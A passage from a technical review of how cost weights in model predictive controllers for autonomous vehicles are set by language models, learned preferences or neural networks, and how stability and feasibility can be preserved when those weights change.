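| Then: "We are very late, please be quick." | 20 m/s | 3.52 m/s | 0.28 m/s² | 10.0 s |

Average speed mostly changed in the requested direction, but the fastest ride was only 12% faster than the slowest. The surrounding traffic limited what the car could do. The last request made the ride rougher, raising the average steering rate from 0.70 to 0.85 radians per second, but the average speed barely changed.

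The comfort results are less convincing. Martinez-Baselga and his co-authors write that comfort-oriented requests led to lower acceleration and steering rates, but for the dizzy passenger this is true only in comparison with the most urgent requests. When the passenger felt better and asked for normal driving, acceleration fell from 0.25 to 0.22 m/s² and the steering rate from 0.67 to 0.62 radians per second. The ride was therefore rougher by these two measures while the passenger was dizzy, although the average steering angle was slightly smaller (28.0 degrees, compared with 28.7). "Be conservative" tied for the highest acceleration in the table. The paper reports one value per measure, without the number of runs or the spread between them. Since MPPI is random, differences this small may be due to chance.

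In a second test, the car had to merge from a ramp while another vehicle did not cooperate. The language model produced one set of scores from a description that put safety before progress, and another from a description in which the car had already merged and the road ahead was clear. With the first set, the car kept a safe distance but was slow to speed up afterwards, while the second set caused a collision.

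The second set's scores left the collision weight at the nominal 100, raised the weight on speed error by 40% and lowered the weight on acceleration by 40%. The large fixed penalty was also in place but did not prevent the crash. The car merged safely when it used the first set before the merge and the second set afterwards, but switching sets requires a person or a scene classifier to recognise when the merge is complete.

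### What does the passenger confirm?

The passenger sees only the description, not the scores, the weights or the target speed. The language model writes the description after choosing the scores, and no other part of the system checks whether the two match. The passenger's acceptance therefore confirms that the model interpreted the request correctly, but not that the numbers will produce the promised ride. The dizzy passenger would probably have accepted a promise of no sudden acceleration or braking, yet the car's average acceleration in that case was slightly higher than in normal driving.

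A description can also be ambiguous. After the passenger objected to the "super fast" proposal because of the traffic, the model's reply was that the car would drive "faster than before" and that the target speed had increased slightly. The new target was 12 m/s, below the 15 m/s of the rejected proposal. The passenger can't tell whether "before" refers to that proposal or to the way the car was already driving.

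Martinez-Baselga and colleagues claim that the confirmation step prevents unintended cost settings from reaching the planner. The step can catch a misunderstood request, but not poorly chosen numbers behind a sensible description. They acknowledge that a language model's explanations may not reflect how it reached its answer, and rely on the passenger to object again during the ride. Their experiments used prepared replies, so the results don't show how often real passengers would notice a problem.

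Checking the ride itself would provide better evidence. Baumann, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models*, built such a check into a one-tenth-scale car. One language-model module compares about two seconds of recorded driving with the person's instruction. If they don't match, it writes a correction, and a second module turns the correction into new MPC weights or constraints. This check can detect a ride rougher than promised, but it still depends on a language model's judgement.

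### Learning from how the passenger felt

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, use no language model. Their controller learns from an emotion score recorded during the ride, which a real car might estimate by monitoring its occupants. At each step it minimises the sum, over the next ten seconds, of

0.5 (w_v J_v + w_M J_M + w_a J_a) + 0.5 J_TTC.

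The first three costs penalize driving below the maximum speed, motion sickness and acceleration. The controller learns their weights, which are positive and add up to 1. J_TTC covers collision risk. It is 0 when the predicted time to a collision is at least 5 seconds, 0.25 at 2.5 seconds and 1 at 0 seconds. Its weight is fixed at 0.5, so a passenger who likes speed can't lower it.

The learning procedure repeats four steps:

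1. The car drives eight episodes of up to a minute each and records the average emotion score for each one.
2. The software selects up to eight pairs of episodes whose comparison is hardest to predict from what it has learned so far. It would choose a pair with predicted odds of 50:50 over one with odds of 95:5.
3. In each pair, it treats the episode with the higher emotion score as the one the passenger prefers.
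4. It updates the probability of each possible weight vector w:

   p(w | choices) ∝ p(w) · Π p(choice | w).

   The average of random samples from this distribution becomes the new set of weights.

Here p(choice | w) is the logistic model for pairwise choices, applied to the costs of whole episodes. The weights must add up to one, so their overall scale can't grow without limit.

Mo and colleagues tested the method on three simulated passengers, each at low, medium and high susceptibility to motion sickness. Alice's emotion score is the car's speed. Bob's score falls with acceleration and sickness. Zoey enjoys speed until her sickness reaches 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, and then her score drops below −1,000. After 256 training episodes per case, the method produced a higher average emotion score over four test episodes than equal weights did in seven of the nine cases.

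The worst result was for Zoey with high susceptibility, whose average score fell from 0.75 to −33.25. Her sickness stayed below her threshold of 1 in three of the four test episodes but reached 1.08 in the fourth. The controller had no constraint at that threshold, and a weighted sum can allow a small excess in exchange for more speed. A higher average can also hide failures. For Alice with low and medium susceptibility, the average rose even though only one of the four episodes improved.

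The learned weights are hard to interpret. Bob's weight on sickness was 0.81 when his susceptibility was low and 0.65 when it was medium, but only 0.03 when it was high. At high susceptibility, 0.42 of the weight was on acceleration, which also affects sickness, so different sets of weights can explain the same choices. Controllers that learned only two of the three weights each had the highest average score in four of the nine cases, while the full version had it in only one.

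A separate supervisor checks the next 1.5 seconds of each plan. If it predicts a collision or a departure from the road, it searches a fixed list of constant steering and acceleration commands. It picks the command that changes speed and heading least among those it predicts to be safe. If none is safe, it picks the command that delays the predicted violation longest.

The supervisor intervened in 1.6% of control steps during training. The car had no collisions in 3,492 training and test episodes, but these total at most 58 hours of driving. On 49 control steps, the supervisor found no safe command on its list. The car also exceeded its motion limits on 106 steps, 90 of them when the optimiser failed and a simple backup plan took over. Sideways acceleration once reached 11.7 m/s², against a limit of 2.2. Mo and colleagues say the backup plan and the supervisor must respect the same limits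 before anyone uses the system in a real vehicle.

The learned weights also affected how close the car came to a collision, even though the weight on collision risk was fixed. With high susceptibility, the shortest time to collision in an episode averaged 1.6 seconds for Alice and 3.8 seconds for Bob.

Unlike the Delft system, this method learns from past rides, so a ride that feels worse than expected counts against the weights that produced it. But a full training run takes more than four hours of driving for one passenger, and it assumes that the passenger's preferences do not change during that time. Responding to a passenger who suddenly feels dizzy would require a faster method.

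### Language models that tune before the controller is used

Language models can also help engineers at design time, when mistakes affect only a simulation. *GA-Agent* (Narimani and Emami, 2026) uses one to configure a genetic algorithm that searches for the three gains of a PID controller. The controller bases its command on the error, the error's accumulated total and the error's rate of change. The algorithm minimises a weighted sum of the squares of tracking error, settling time, overshoot and control effort. After each complete search, the language model uses the results to set new weights, search ranges and search size.

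In one example, the first search for an underwater vehicle's controller found one that met three of the four targets, but its control effort was 0.95, and the target was 0.1. The language model set the weight on effort to 10, then 20, then 30, and reduced the other weights to 0.05 or less. Effort fell to 0.291, 0.212 and finally 0.092. The model also narrowed the search ranges and enlarged the search, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

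Narimani and Emami tested the method on eight simulated systems, with five runs each. The method met all the targets in every run, while a single search with equal, fixed weights met 81% on average. A stronger baseline, which used a second genetic algorithm to choose the weights, met 96.3% of the targets. Two versions of the language-model method that also received a description of the system met 96.9% and 95.0%. Their main advantage was that they needed fewer simulations, averaging 1,550 and 1,147, compared with 1,813 for the stronger baseline.

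The earlier *AgenticControl* (Narimani and Emami, 2025) uses language models to choose controller gains directly, without objective weights. One model proposes the gains, another evaluates the simulated result, and a third decides when to stop. In a test on a motor, the third model ended the search after 27 attempts, although the settling time was 3.76 seconds and the target was 3 seconds. GA-Agent instead uses a fixed rule that stops the search when all targets are met or the budget runs out. The Delft passenger has no numerical targets to check before accepting new weights.

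### Delay

A language model can take far longer to answer than a controller takes to plan. *RobotxR1* (2025) reports response times of 9.12 and 5.84 seconds for two requests to change MPC settings, measured on an embedded computer for robots. A controller running 50 times a second would complete 456 steps in 9.12 seconds, and a car at 20 m/s would travel 182 metres.

Baumann and colleagues run the language model separately from the MPC controller, which keeps using its old settings until new ones arrive. This works for a general preference, such as a smoother ride, but it doesn't work well for a change that must take effect partway through a manoeuvre. The Delft car's lane merges took about ten seconds, so an answer that took nine seconds would arrive when the merge was almost over, and the passenger would still need time to read the description.

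Smaller models can shorten the delay, but they may make more mistakes. *Talk to Me, Jarvis* (2026) compares models that sort commands for autonomous racing cars into categories. Local models were less accurate than online ones but much faster, and the developers prioritized speed.

### Inconsistent answers and vague requests

The most direct evidence on consistency comes from the earlier mobile robot, which also used GPT-4o-mini. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues gave the model each of six requests ten times. It set suitable weights in 8 of 10 attempts for "Be smoother" and in all 10 for each of the other five. Even after ten successes in ten attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 26%, so the test is too small to show that the model handles those five reliably.

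The Delft system sets the language model's temperature to 0 (unrelated to the temperature in MPPI), so the model always chooses the most likely next word. This reduces random variation, but the answer still depends on the conversation. The target speed stayed at 15 m/s when the passenger asked for safe driving after the "super fast" settings were in use, but the model lowered it to 12 m/s when the passenger used the same words to object before those settings took effect.

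Results also depend on the choice of language model. GA-Agent met between 62.5% and 100% of its targets across seven models. In a test of AgenticControl with five models and ten runs per model, GPT-4o-mini had the most variable results. Both tests used design tasks, so they offer only indirect evidence about passenger requests.

Vague requests are another source of error. "I'm feeling dizzy" could mean the passenger wants gentler steering, a lower speed or a stop. *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (2024) tested a model that adjusts a real car's controller, and counted how often people took over the driving. With direct instructions, people took over on 5.56% of trips when the model adjusted the controller and 19.44% when the controller used default settings. With indirect instructions, the rates rose to 8.33% and 36.11%.

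The model therefore helped even when people only hinted at what they wanted. But the default controller is a weak baseline because it cannot respond to any request. The results also provide little evidence of how much harder indirect requests are for the model. All four rates are multiples of 1/36, and if each group had 36 trips, people took over on two trips after direct instructions and three after indirect ones.

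## Does the controller stay safe and stable when its weights keep changing?

A language model may change a car's weights a few times during a trip, while the racing network changes them 50 times a second. Whether this is safe depends on three guarantees. Recursive feasibility means if the controller has a plan now, it will have one at every later step. For soft constraints, the useful guarantee is that the controller breaks a limit only when every possible plan would break it. Closed-loop stability means the system stays near its target and converges to it. Weight changes need not affect recursive feasibility, but they can weaken soft constraints and destroy stability, even if the controller is stable under each fixed set of weights.

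### Will there always be a next plan?

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a parked lorry and can brake at up to 5 m/s², so it needs 40 metres to stop. Its MPC controller plans two seconds ahead, with a hard constraint against hitting the lorry. Until the car is 40 metres away, it can hold 20 m/s for two seconds without violating the constraint, so a controller with a high weight on speed doesn't brake. After that, it brakes only as hard as it must to avoid a collision in the next two seconds, which is too gently to stop in time. Soon even full braking would hit the lorry within two seconds, and the control problem has no solution. With a high weight on keeping its distance, the controller would have braked earlier and stopped.

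Feasibility depends on the weights here because the plan may end in a state from which the system can't stay within its limits. The usual remedy is to make every plan end in a terminal set, which is a set of states from which a simple, known control law can keep the system within all its limits forever. For the car, the terminal set could be the states where it is standing still in front of the lorry, and the control law would keep it there. The horizon then has to be at least four seconds, since the car needs that long to stop.

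With a terminal set, the proof of recursive feasibility takes five steps:

1. Suppose the current plan u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} respects every constraint and ends at a state x_N in the terminal set.
2. The controller applies u₀. If the model is exact, the system arrives at the predicted state x₁.
3. Drop u₀ from the plan and add the terminal law's input κ(x_N) at the end. The shifted plan is u₁, …, u_{N−1}, κ(x_N).
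4. The inputs kept from the old plan still respect the constraints. So does the new last input, because x_N was in the terminal set, and the system stays in that set afterwards.
5. The controller therefore has at least one admissible plan at the next step, and the same argument applies at every step after that.

The weights don't appear in any of these steps, so the shifted plan is admissible no matter which plan the weights lead the controller to pick. *Multiobjective model predictive control* (Bemporad and Muñoz de la Peña, 2009) uses this argument for linear systems whose weights change at every step.

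The argument can fail if the terminal set changes along with the weights. Designers often use the optimal unconstrained controller for the chosen weights as the terminal law. In the one-dimensional system with inputs limited to 0.5, the law for weights (1, 1) has a gain of 0.62 and stays within the limit for states up to 0.81. The law for weights (10, 1) has a gain of 0.92 and stays within it only up to 0.55. With a one-step horizon, the first controller's optimization has a solution from any state up to 1.31, and the second's only up to 1.05. If the weights change from (1, 1) to (10, 1) at x = 1.2, the optimization has no solution. Using the same terminal law and set for all weights avoids this problem, although the law will not be optimal for most of them.

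### Disturbances and solver failures

The second step of the proof assumes that the car ends up exactly where the model predicted. If the road is slightly slippery and the brakes deliver only 4.9 m/s², the car needs 40.8 metres to stop instead of 40. A plan that used all the available space then ends in a collision. Designers can allow for this by planning with tighter limits than the real ones. With an assumed braking rate of 4.5 m/s², for example, the controller would reserve 44.4 metres. Weights matter more without such a margin, because a high weight on speed tends to push plans up to the limits.

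The constraints must also stay the same. If a pedestrian steps into the road, the shifted plan may hit them, whatever the weights are.

Finally, the proof guarantees that a plan exists, but not that the solver will find it in time. Zarrouki and colleagues limit their racing controller's solver to 25 iterations for each quadratic subproblem and end a training episode after repeated solver failures. A controller can store the shifted plan and use it if the solver fails, since the proof covers that plan. A simpler backup may violate the limits, as one did in Mo and colleagues' simulated car.

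### How large must the penalty on a soft constraint be?

A softened limit stays in force only if breaking it costs more than it saves. Let v(s) be the lowest cost the controller can achieve, before any penalty, when it exceeds the limit by s. In a convex problem, the first small violation saves the most per unit, and each further unit saves less. Call that initial rate λ. It is the dual variable of the corresponding hard constraint, and it gives

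v(s) ≥ v(0) − λs.

With a penalty of p per unit of violation, the total cost is at least v(0) + (p − λ)s. If p is greater than λ, the lowest cost is at s = 0, and the soft constraint gives the same plan as a hard one. Such a penalty is called exact. If p is less than λ, a small violation lowers the total cost, so the controller breaks the limit even though a plan within the limit exists. With several limits, each penalty has to exceed the dual variable of its own limit.

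The dual variable depends on the other weights. In the one-dimensional system, starting at x = 1 with an input limit of 0.5, the dual variable equals P − r whenever the limit is active. The table shows what happens if the penalty stays at 1 while the other weights change.

| q | r | Penalty needed | First input with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.18 | −0.60 |
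| 10 | 1 | 9.92 | −0.87 |

A penalty that is exact for the first set of weights lets the controller exceed the limit by about 75% with the last set. The controller also exceeds the limit if a learned model sets the penalty too low. For example, with q = r = 1 and a penalty of 0.3, the first input is −0.56.

The penalty therefore has to exceed the largest dual variable over all the states the system may visit and all the weights the model may output. The simplest approach is to bound those weights, calculate or estimate the maximum, and fix the penalty above it. The Delft car's collision penalty is a fixed amount that doesn't grow with the size of the violation, so it has to exceed the largest reduction in the rest of the objective that any plan could achieve by crossing the threshold.

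If no plan can respect the limit, a controller with an exact penalty returns a plan that violates it, whereas a hard constraint would leave the controller with no plan. Very large penalties can also cause numerical problems in the solver.

### Why static weights can guarantee stability

The shifted plan also provides the standard proof of stability. Let V(x) be the optimal cost from state x, and let ℓ(x, u) be the weighted cost of one step. The shifted plan leaves out the step the system has just taken and adds one at the end. Suppose the designer has chosen a terminal cost F that falls by at least the cost of each step taken under the terminal law:

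F(next state) + ℓ(x, κ(x)) ≤ F(x).

The added step then never makes the plan more expensive. The new optimal plan costs no more than the shifted one, so

V(x₁) ≤ V(x₀) − ℓ(x₀, u₀).

The optimal cost falls at every step by at least the cost of that step. Since it can't fall below zero, the step costs must approach zero. If the step cost is positive everywhere except at the target, the system converges to the target. A quantity that falls in this way along every path is called a Lyapunov function.

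In the one-dimensional system with weights (1, 1), V(x) = 1.618x². From x = 1, the first step adds 1.382 to the objective and moves the system to x = 0.382, where V is 0.236, which equals 1.618 − 1.382.

If the weights now change to (10, 1), the optimal cost V at the same state rises from 0.236 to 1.593, because the formula for V depends on the weights. V still falls while the new weights are in use, but another change may raise it again, so the proof no longer shows that V falls in the long run.

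This jump does no harm in the one-dimensional system. Every pair of positive weights gives a gain between 0 and 1, so the error shrinks at every step, whatever order the weights are used in. Systems with two or more states may not have this protection.

### Two stable modes that become unstable together

Suppose a system has two modes. In each one, the next state is the current state multiplied by a matrix:

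A = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and B = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]].

Both eigenvalues of each matrix are 0.5, so the state dies away if either mode runs on its own. From (0, 1), mode A gives (2, 0.5), (2, 0.25), (1.5, 0.125) and (1, 0.06), and the state keeps shrinking after that. If A and B alternate, the same starting point leads to (2, 0.5), (1, 4.25), (9, 2.1) and (4.5, 19.1). Two steps together multiply the state by

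BA = [[0.25, 1], [1, 4.25]],

whose larger eigenvalue is about 4.49. Each mode turns one component of the state into a larger amount of the other before both die away. Switching at the wrong moment passes that temporary growth to the other mode, which amplifies it again.

These matrices are generic modes, not two tunings of one MPC controller. They prove that switching can cause instability even when each mode is stable on its own, but not that any particular pair of MPC weights behaves this way. Müller and Allgöwer make the same general point in *Model predictive control of switched nonlinear systems under average dwell-time*, and Bemporad and Muñoz de la Peña warn that arbitrarily switching MPC weights may cause instability.

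The warning applies to the catalogue of weight sets that Zarrouki and colleagues used in 2024. They call the network's choices safe because each set is valid for an MPC controller that never switches to another. This does not prove that switching between sets is stable. Engineers who update a neural controller while it is running face the same problem. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (2026) examines when an updated controller can replace the current one without losing stability.

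### Choosing the nearest weights that keep the cost falling

Bemporad and Muñoz de la Peña let a person or another system request any weights at any time, but they check the request before using it. Their controller repeats these steps:

1. It takes the shifted plan and calculates its cost under the previous weights. Call this cost J_a.
2. Among all non-negative weights that add up to 1, it looks for those whose optimal cost from the current state is at most J_a.
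3. It chooses the ones closest to the requested weights.
4. It optimises the plan with these weights and applies the first input.

If α stands for the weights and α_d for the requested ones, steps 2 and 3 solve

minimise f(α − α_d), subject to V(x, α) ≤ J_a,

where f measures the difference between the two. The previous weights always satisfy the constraint, so the controller can fall back on them. The argument for static weights shows that J_a is lower than the previous optimal cost by at least the cost of the last step. The optimal cost therefore keeps falling even when the weights change, and the system converges whatever weights anyone requests.

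Suppose the shifted plan has remaining costs of 2 for time and 5 for discomfort, so J_a is 3.5 with equal weights. The only alternative is a gentler plan with costs of 4 and 3.2. If the passenger asks for weights of 0.2 on time and 0.8 on comfort, the gentler plan costs 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 3.2 = 3.36. This is below 3.5, so the controller accepts the request. If the passenger asks for 0.4 on time instead, the best plan costs 3.52 and the controller rejects the request. The nearest acceptable weight on time is 0.375, which puts slightly more weight on comfort than the passenger requested.

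The proof assumes a linear model, convex costs and no disturbances. Each objective must also grow with the distance from the target. Jerk alone does not qualify because it is zero at any constant speed, but a designer could fix this by adding a small tracking term. Bemporad and Muñoz de la Peña consider the most restrictive condition to be that one terminal control law must work for all objectives.

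The rule can also delay a requested weight change or block it permanently. In the one-dimensional system with a long horizon, suppose the weights are (1, 1) and the request is (10, 1), expressed as a shift of weight from x² + u² to 10x² + u². At x = 0.382, J_a is 0.236 and the requested weights have an optimal cost of 1.593, so the controller rejects the change. It would do the same at every other state, because the requested weights always have the higher cost. A change from (10, 1) to (1, 1) would pass immediately, so the controller in this example can become gentler but can't become more aggressive again.

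The proof would also work with a weaker test, because it only requires the cost to fall by some fixed share of each step's cost. If the designer requires a fall of just 1% of the last step's cost, the limit at x = 0.382 is 1.618 − 0.014 = 1.604, and the controller can accept (10, 1). But the cost may then fall much more slowly.

Step 2 can take a lot of computation because the controller needs the optimal cost for many possible weights. Bemporad and Muñoz de la Peña reduce the work by calculating explicit formulas in advance for piecewise linear costs, and for one quadratic cost combined with piecewise linear ones. The usual car controller, with several squared objectives, fits neither case.

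*Backup Plan Constrained Model Predictive Control* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) adapts the rule to the sampling-based planner MPPI. A simulated aircraft flies to its destination while trying to keep alternative landing sites within reach. The requested weights favour nearby sites, with a minimum weight on the main destination. To check a request, the controller calculates the cost of the old plan under the new weights, without searching for a better plan. This cost is linear in the weights, so finding the nearest acceptable weights is a small quadratic program.

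The simpler check is stricter. In the example with the passenger, the old plan would have a cost of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.4 under the requested weights, which is above 3.5, so the weights stay equal. With two objectives, weight can move only towards the one with the lower remaining cost, so the check blocks a request for comfort when a lot of discomfort lies ahead. Kim and colleagues also leave the last step and the terminal cost out of the comparison, and sampling finds only approximate optima, so the proof for linear MPC doesn't cover their controller.

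### A limit on every objective

A designer can also let the weights change freely and restrict which plans the controller can choose. In *Multiobjective Model Predictive Control for Stabilizing Cost Criteria*, Grüne and Stieler require that each objective's predicted cost be no higher under the new plan than under the shifted one. The shifted plan always meets this requirement, so adding the requirement doesn't make the problem infeasible. Each objective's predicted cost then falls at every step, and the system converges even if the controller uses arbitrary weights to choose among the remaining plans. The proof covers nonlinear systems.

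Grüne and Stieler also bound the performance of each objective separately. An objective's total cost over the whole run is at most the value predicted by the first plan, so an operator can calculate the bounds before the system starts to move.

Like the similar limit in Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp's controller, this one leaves less room to respond to a new preference. The passenger's gentler plan would raise the remaining time cost from 2 to 4, so the controller is not allowed to use it, whatever the weights. The first plan has no such limits, so it largely determines the compromise for the rest of the trip.

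The proof also assumes that all the objectives are lowest at the same steady state. For a car with a target speed of 20 m/s, this is true if every objective measures a deviation from steady driving at that speed. Including total fuel use as an objective would violate the assumption, because fuel use is lowest when the car stands still.

*Multi-Objective Learning Model Predictive Control* (Nair, Vallon and Borrelli, 2024) extends such limits to repeated tasks. Its example is a fleet of electric delivery vehicles whose scheduler relies on earlier time and energy figures, so the controller may never use more time or more energy on a route than it did on the previous run. The paper proves that the controller meets this limit for linear systems with convex costs, and that if the runs settle on one trajectory, it is Pareto-optimal. The weights affect which improvements the controller looks for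 but not the guarantee. However, a vehicle can never make up time by using more energy than on its previous run, even if the operator would now prefer it.

### Weights that depend on the state or fade with time

If a fixed formula sets the weight from the predicted state and input at every point of the plan, the formula becomes part of a single, more complicated cost function. That function stays the same from one plan to the next, so the ordinary stability proof can apply. The racing network, however, changes the cost function between plans.

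Maree and Imsland, in *Performance and Stability for Combined Economic and Regulatory Control in MPC*, use such a formula to combine an economic cost e with a tracking cost c. Here e is measured relative to the best steady state, so it is negative when the system is temporarily more profitable. The weight m on the economic cost is as large as possible while

γ ≤ m e + (1 − m) c ≤ (1 + ε) c,

where γ is positive everywhere except at the target and ε is a small number. The lower bound keeps the combined cost positive, and the upper bound lets the terminal cost do its job.

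Suppose γ is one eighth of c. Far from the target, with c = 4 and e = −2, the largest allowed weight is 3.5/6 = 0.58. Ten times closer, c shrinks to 0.04 because it is quadratic, while e may shrink only to −0.2, so the largest weight is 0.035/0.24 = 0.15. The controller therefore shifts its emphasis from profit to tracking as it nears the target, which Maree and Imsland observed in a simulated chemical reactor. The limit rules out any profit that would require a larger weight, which matters most for a plant that is nearly always close to the target.

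A controller can also stay stable under a temporary preference. *A Model Predictive Control Scheme with Additional Performance Index for Transient Behavior* proves that a stabilising controller still converges if the designer adds a cost term whose total over all future time is finite. For example, a request for comfort could add a bounded cost that halves every second. But the request loses its effect over time, so this approach doesn't suit a passenger who wants a gentle ride for the whole trip.

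### Waiting between changes

If the cost falls far enough between weight changes, it can absorb the jumps. Suppose V falls by at least a fraction ρ at every step, and a weight change multiplies it by at most μ. After n steps with one change every τ steps,

V ≤ μ^(n/τ) (1 − ρ)ⁿ V₀.

The right-hand side shrinks over time if (ln μ)/τ + ln(1 − ρ) is negative, which means

τ > ln μ / −ln(1 − ρ).

For μ = 4 and ρ = 0.2, the bound is 1.386/0.223, or about 6.2 steps. The proof therefore works with one change every seven steps, where 4 × 0.8⁷ = 0.84 is below 1, but not with one every six, where 4 × 0.8⁶ = 1.05.

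The waiting time between changes only has to hold on average. Müller and Allgöwer allow up to N₀ + T/τ changes in any period of length T, where τ is the average waiting time and N₀ permits a short burst. Their result applies to continuous-time systems whose dynamics change together with the cost, and it requires τ > ln μ/λ, where λ is the rate at which the cost decays. *Improving performance in model predictive control* (Müller and Allgöwer, 2013) covers the case in which only the cost function changes.

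At 50 steps a second, 6.2 steps last 0.12 seconds, a delay a passenger wouldn't notice. A language model that takes several seconds to answer would already satisfy the condition, but the racing network would have to skip about six of every seven weight updates.

Alternatively, the network can make smaller changes. With ρ = 0.2, the weights can change at every step if each change raises the cost by a factor of less than 1/0.8 = 1.25. The designer can ensure this by limiting the increase in every weight, including those in the terminal cost, to less than 25% per step. The old plan would then cost less than 1.25 times as much under the new weights, and the new optimal plan would cost no more than the old one. Without such a limit, weights between 0.1 and 10 could give a μ of up to 100, which would raise the bound to 20.6 steps, or 0.41 seconds.

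These figures can be pessimistic. Only the ratios between weights affect behaviour, so a designer may rescale each set before calculating μ. In the one-dimensional system, the optimal costs for weights (1, 1) and (10, 1) differ by a factor of 6.75 at every state. Dividing the second set of weights by 6.75 makes the costs equal, so μ is 1 and no waiting time is needed. In systems with several states, rescaling usually removes only part of the difference.

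The designer also needs a value of ρ that holds for every set of weights. Müller and Allgöwer describe ways to estimate μ and the decay rate. Some of these estimates rely on worst-case bounds, which tend to make the waiting time longer than necessary. For a finite catalogue of weight sets, a designer could calculate the waiting time in advance and compare it with the network's switching interval.

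Müller and Allgöwer also consider late detection, which matters if a car drives onto ice and the controller keeps using its old model for a while. If the cost can grow at a rate λ_u during a delay of up to δ, the condition becomes

τ > (ln μ + (λ + λ_u) δ)/λ.

With μ = 4, λ = 0.223 per step, λ_u = 0.1 and a delay of two steps, the waiting time rises from 6.2 to 9.1 steps.

### Switching between several controllers

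*Novel Multi-objective Switched Model Predictive Control with Feasibility and Stability Guarantees* (Niepötter, Grimm and Cunis, 2025) describes a method that runs several MPC controllers in parallel, each with its own weights, terminal law and terminal set. At every step, each controller computes a plan, and a supervisor selects one and applies its first input to the system. The supervisor can use a performance measure that would be hard to include in the controllers' own cost functions.

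Recursive feasibility holds for any order of switching, however fast, because each controller's plan must also satisfy the other controllers' constraints from the second step onwards and end in their terminal sets. The newly active controller therefore has at least one admissible plan after a switch. Each terminal set must also work with every controller's terminal law. Niepötter and colleagues leave the computation of such sets to future work.

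The system may not stay stable if the supervisor switches between controllers arbitrarily. The supervisor may therefore reactivate a controller only if that controller's optimal cost is at least a set margin lower than when it was last activated. If a comfort controller took over at a cost of 10 and the margin is 1, it may take over again only at a cost of 9 or less. This rule sets no minimum waiting time, but it can block a switch that the supervisor would otherwise make.

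The test was a five-second simulation of an aircraft recovering from a disturbed angle of attack. To keep the aircraft's total energy close to its cruising value, the supervisor could switch between a controller with high weights on the state and one with high weights on the inputs.

| Controller | Energy deviation, no disturbance | Energy deviation, with disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, except a lower one on speed | 4.69 MJ | 4.87 MJ |
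| High weights on the state | 7.80 MJ | 7.95 MJ |
| High weights on the inputs | 3.79 MJ | 4.23 MJ |
| Switching | 3.65 MJ | 4.15 MJ |

Switching was 3.7% better than the best static controller without the disturbance and 1.9% better with it. These gains are small for the extra computation, and nobody tuned the three static controllers for the energy measure, so better static weights might have performed as well as switching. Without the disturbance, the stability rule never blocked a switch, so the example provides little evidence of how much the rule can reduce performance.

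Niepötter and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may be too strict for real systems, where disturbances can raise the optimal cost. Their second version softens the requirement that each plan start from the measured state, so every controller always has a solution. It also relaxes the switching rule according to the size of the disturbance. This version guarantees only that the final error stays within a bound that depends on the disturbance. It assumes the aircraft is stable without a controller and the supervisor has access to the current disturbance value.

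### Stable control with bad weights

A controller can satisfy all these conditions and still perform badly. With r/q = 1,000, the one-dimensional controller is stable and always has a feasible plan, but it removes only about 3% of the remaining error at each step, so it takes 95 steps to remove 95% of the initial error. Even if a passenger had asked for a fast response, a network that always output these weights would satisfy every condition, because weights that never change can't cause a jump in the cost.

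A controller that converges can also make large errors along the way. If μ = 4 and the waiting-time rule permits a burst of three extra changes, the bound on V grows by a factor of 4³ = 64. For a quadratic cost, this corresponds to an error eight times as large. Hard constraints can limit these errors, but only in the quantities they cover.

Most of the proofs cover reaching a fixed target, but a racing car follows a line and a speed that change constantly. A designer can apply the same reasoning to the errors relative to that line only if the car can follow it exactly and the terminal law works at every point along it. Neither condition is easy to establish near the limits of grip.

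## How can the outputs of a weight-setting model be restricted and checked?

Even if a designer cannot prove that a controller stays stable as its weights change, they can still limit which weights the model may output. One of the strictest limits is to let the model choose only from a catalogue of weight sets that engineers have tested in advance. Zarrouki and colleagues built such a catalogue in 2024 for a simulated Volkswagen T7, a full-size research vehicle with a top speed of 37.5 m/s.

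### A catalogue of tested weight sets

Each entry in the catalogue holds seven numbers: the five weights in the car's cost and the two penalties for breaking softened limits. The software builds the catalogue as follows:

1. It simulates 50 random entries and then 400 more that Bayesian optimisation selects. Each of these 450 trials returns the largest lateral error and the root-mean-square speed error.
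2. It searches separately for entries that suit bends and entries that suit straights. If an entry breaks the controller's limits or strays too far from the line on either, the software rejects it for both.
3. A separate surrogate model learns from the failures and estimates the chance that an untried entry will pass. The search multiplies the expected gain in hypervolume by a factor based on this estimate, which steers it away from entries that will probably fail.
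4. Clustering thins out the Pareto-optimal entries. It keeps the best one for each objective and one representative of each group with similar results.

The final catalogue has 26 entries: 11 for straights, 11 for bends and four compromises. Zarrouki and colleagues describe these entries as cluster centres. A cluster centre is an average of tested weights, so it has not been tested itself. Anyone who copies the method should use the tested entry nearest to each centre or simulate the final catalogue again.

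A network trained with PPO then picks an entry every 1.6 seconds (80 control steps). It receives the car's speed, its recent errors, and the planned speed and yaw rate for the next three seconds. Training on the Monteblanco and Modena circuits took about three hours.

On Monteblanco, the trained network used the entries for straights on long straights and shifted through the compromise entries to those for bends as the track curved. Of the static entries, one had the smallest lateral errors but the largest speed errors, and another had the reverse. The network's lateral errors were roughly as small as the first entry's, and its largest speed error was roughly as small as the second's. The network also beat the static entries on the Las Vegas Motor Speedway, which neither the search nor the training had used. A network trained only at Las Vegas did slightly better there.

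### What does "beyond the Pareto front" mean?

Zarrouki and colleagues describe this performance as "beyond the Pareto front", meaning that no catalogue entry used alone gave as good a combination of lateral and speed error. This is possible because their front contains only the outcomes of static weights, not everything the controller could do. Changing the weights during a run can produce other outcomes, as on the delivery robot's two-leg trip.

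The comparison somewhat favours the network because the search minimised the largest lateral error, while the network's reward and the published comparison both use the root-mean-square lateral error. Static entries tuned for that measure might have come closer to the network's result. The two measures also leave out jerk and steering rate, so they do not show whether the extra accuracy made the ride rougher.

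### Is an untrained network safe?

Zarrouki and colleagues argue that even an untrained network "guarantees a safe and optimal performance" because every entry in the catalogue works on its own. In their test on Monteblanco, an untrained network performed about as well as both a human expert's weights and a compromise entry from the catalogue. They take this as proof that the method is safe.

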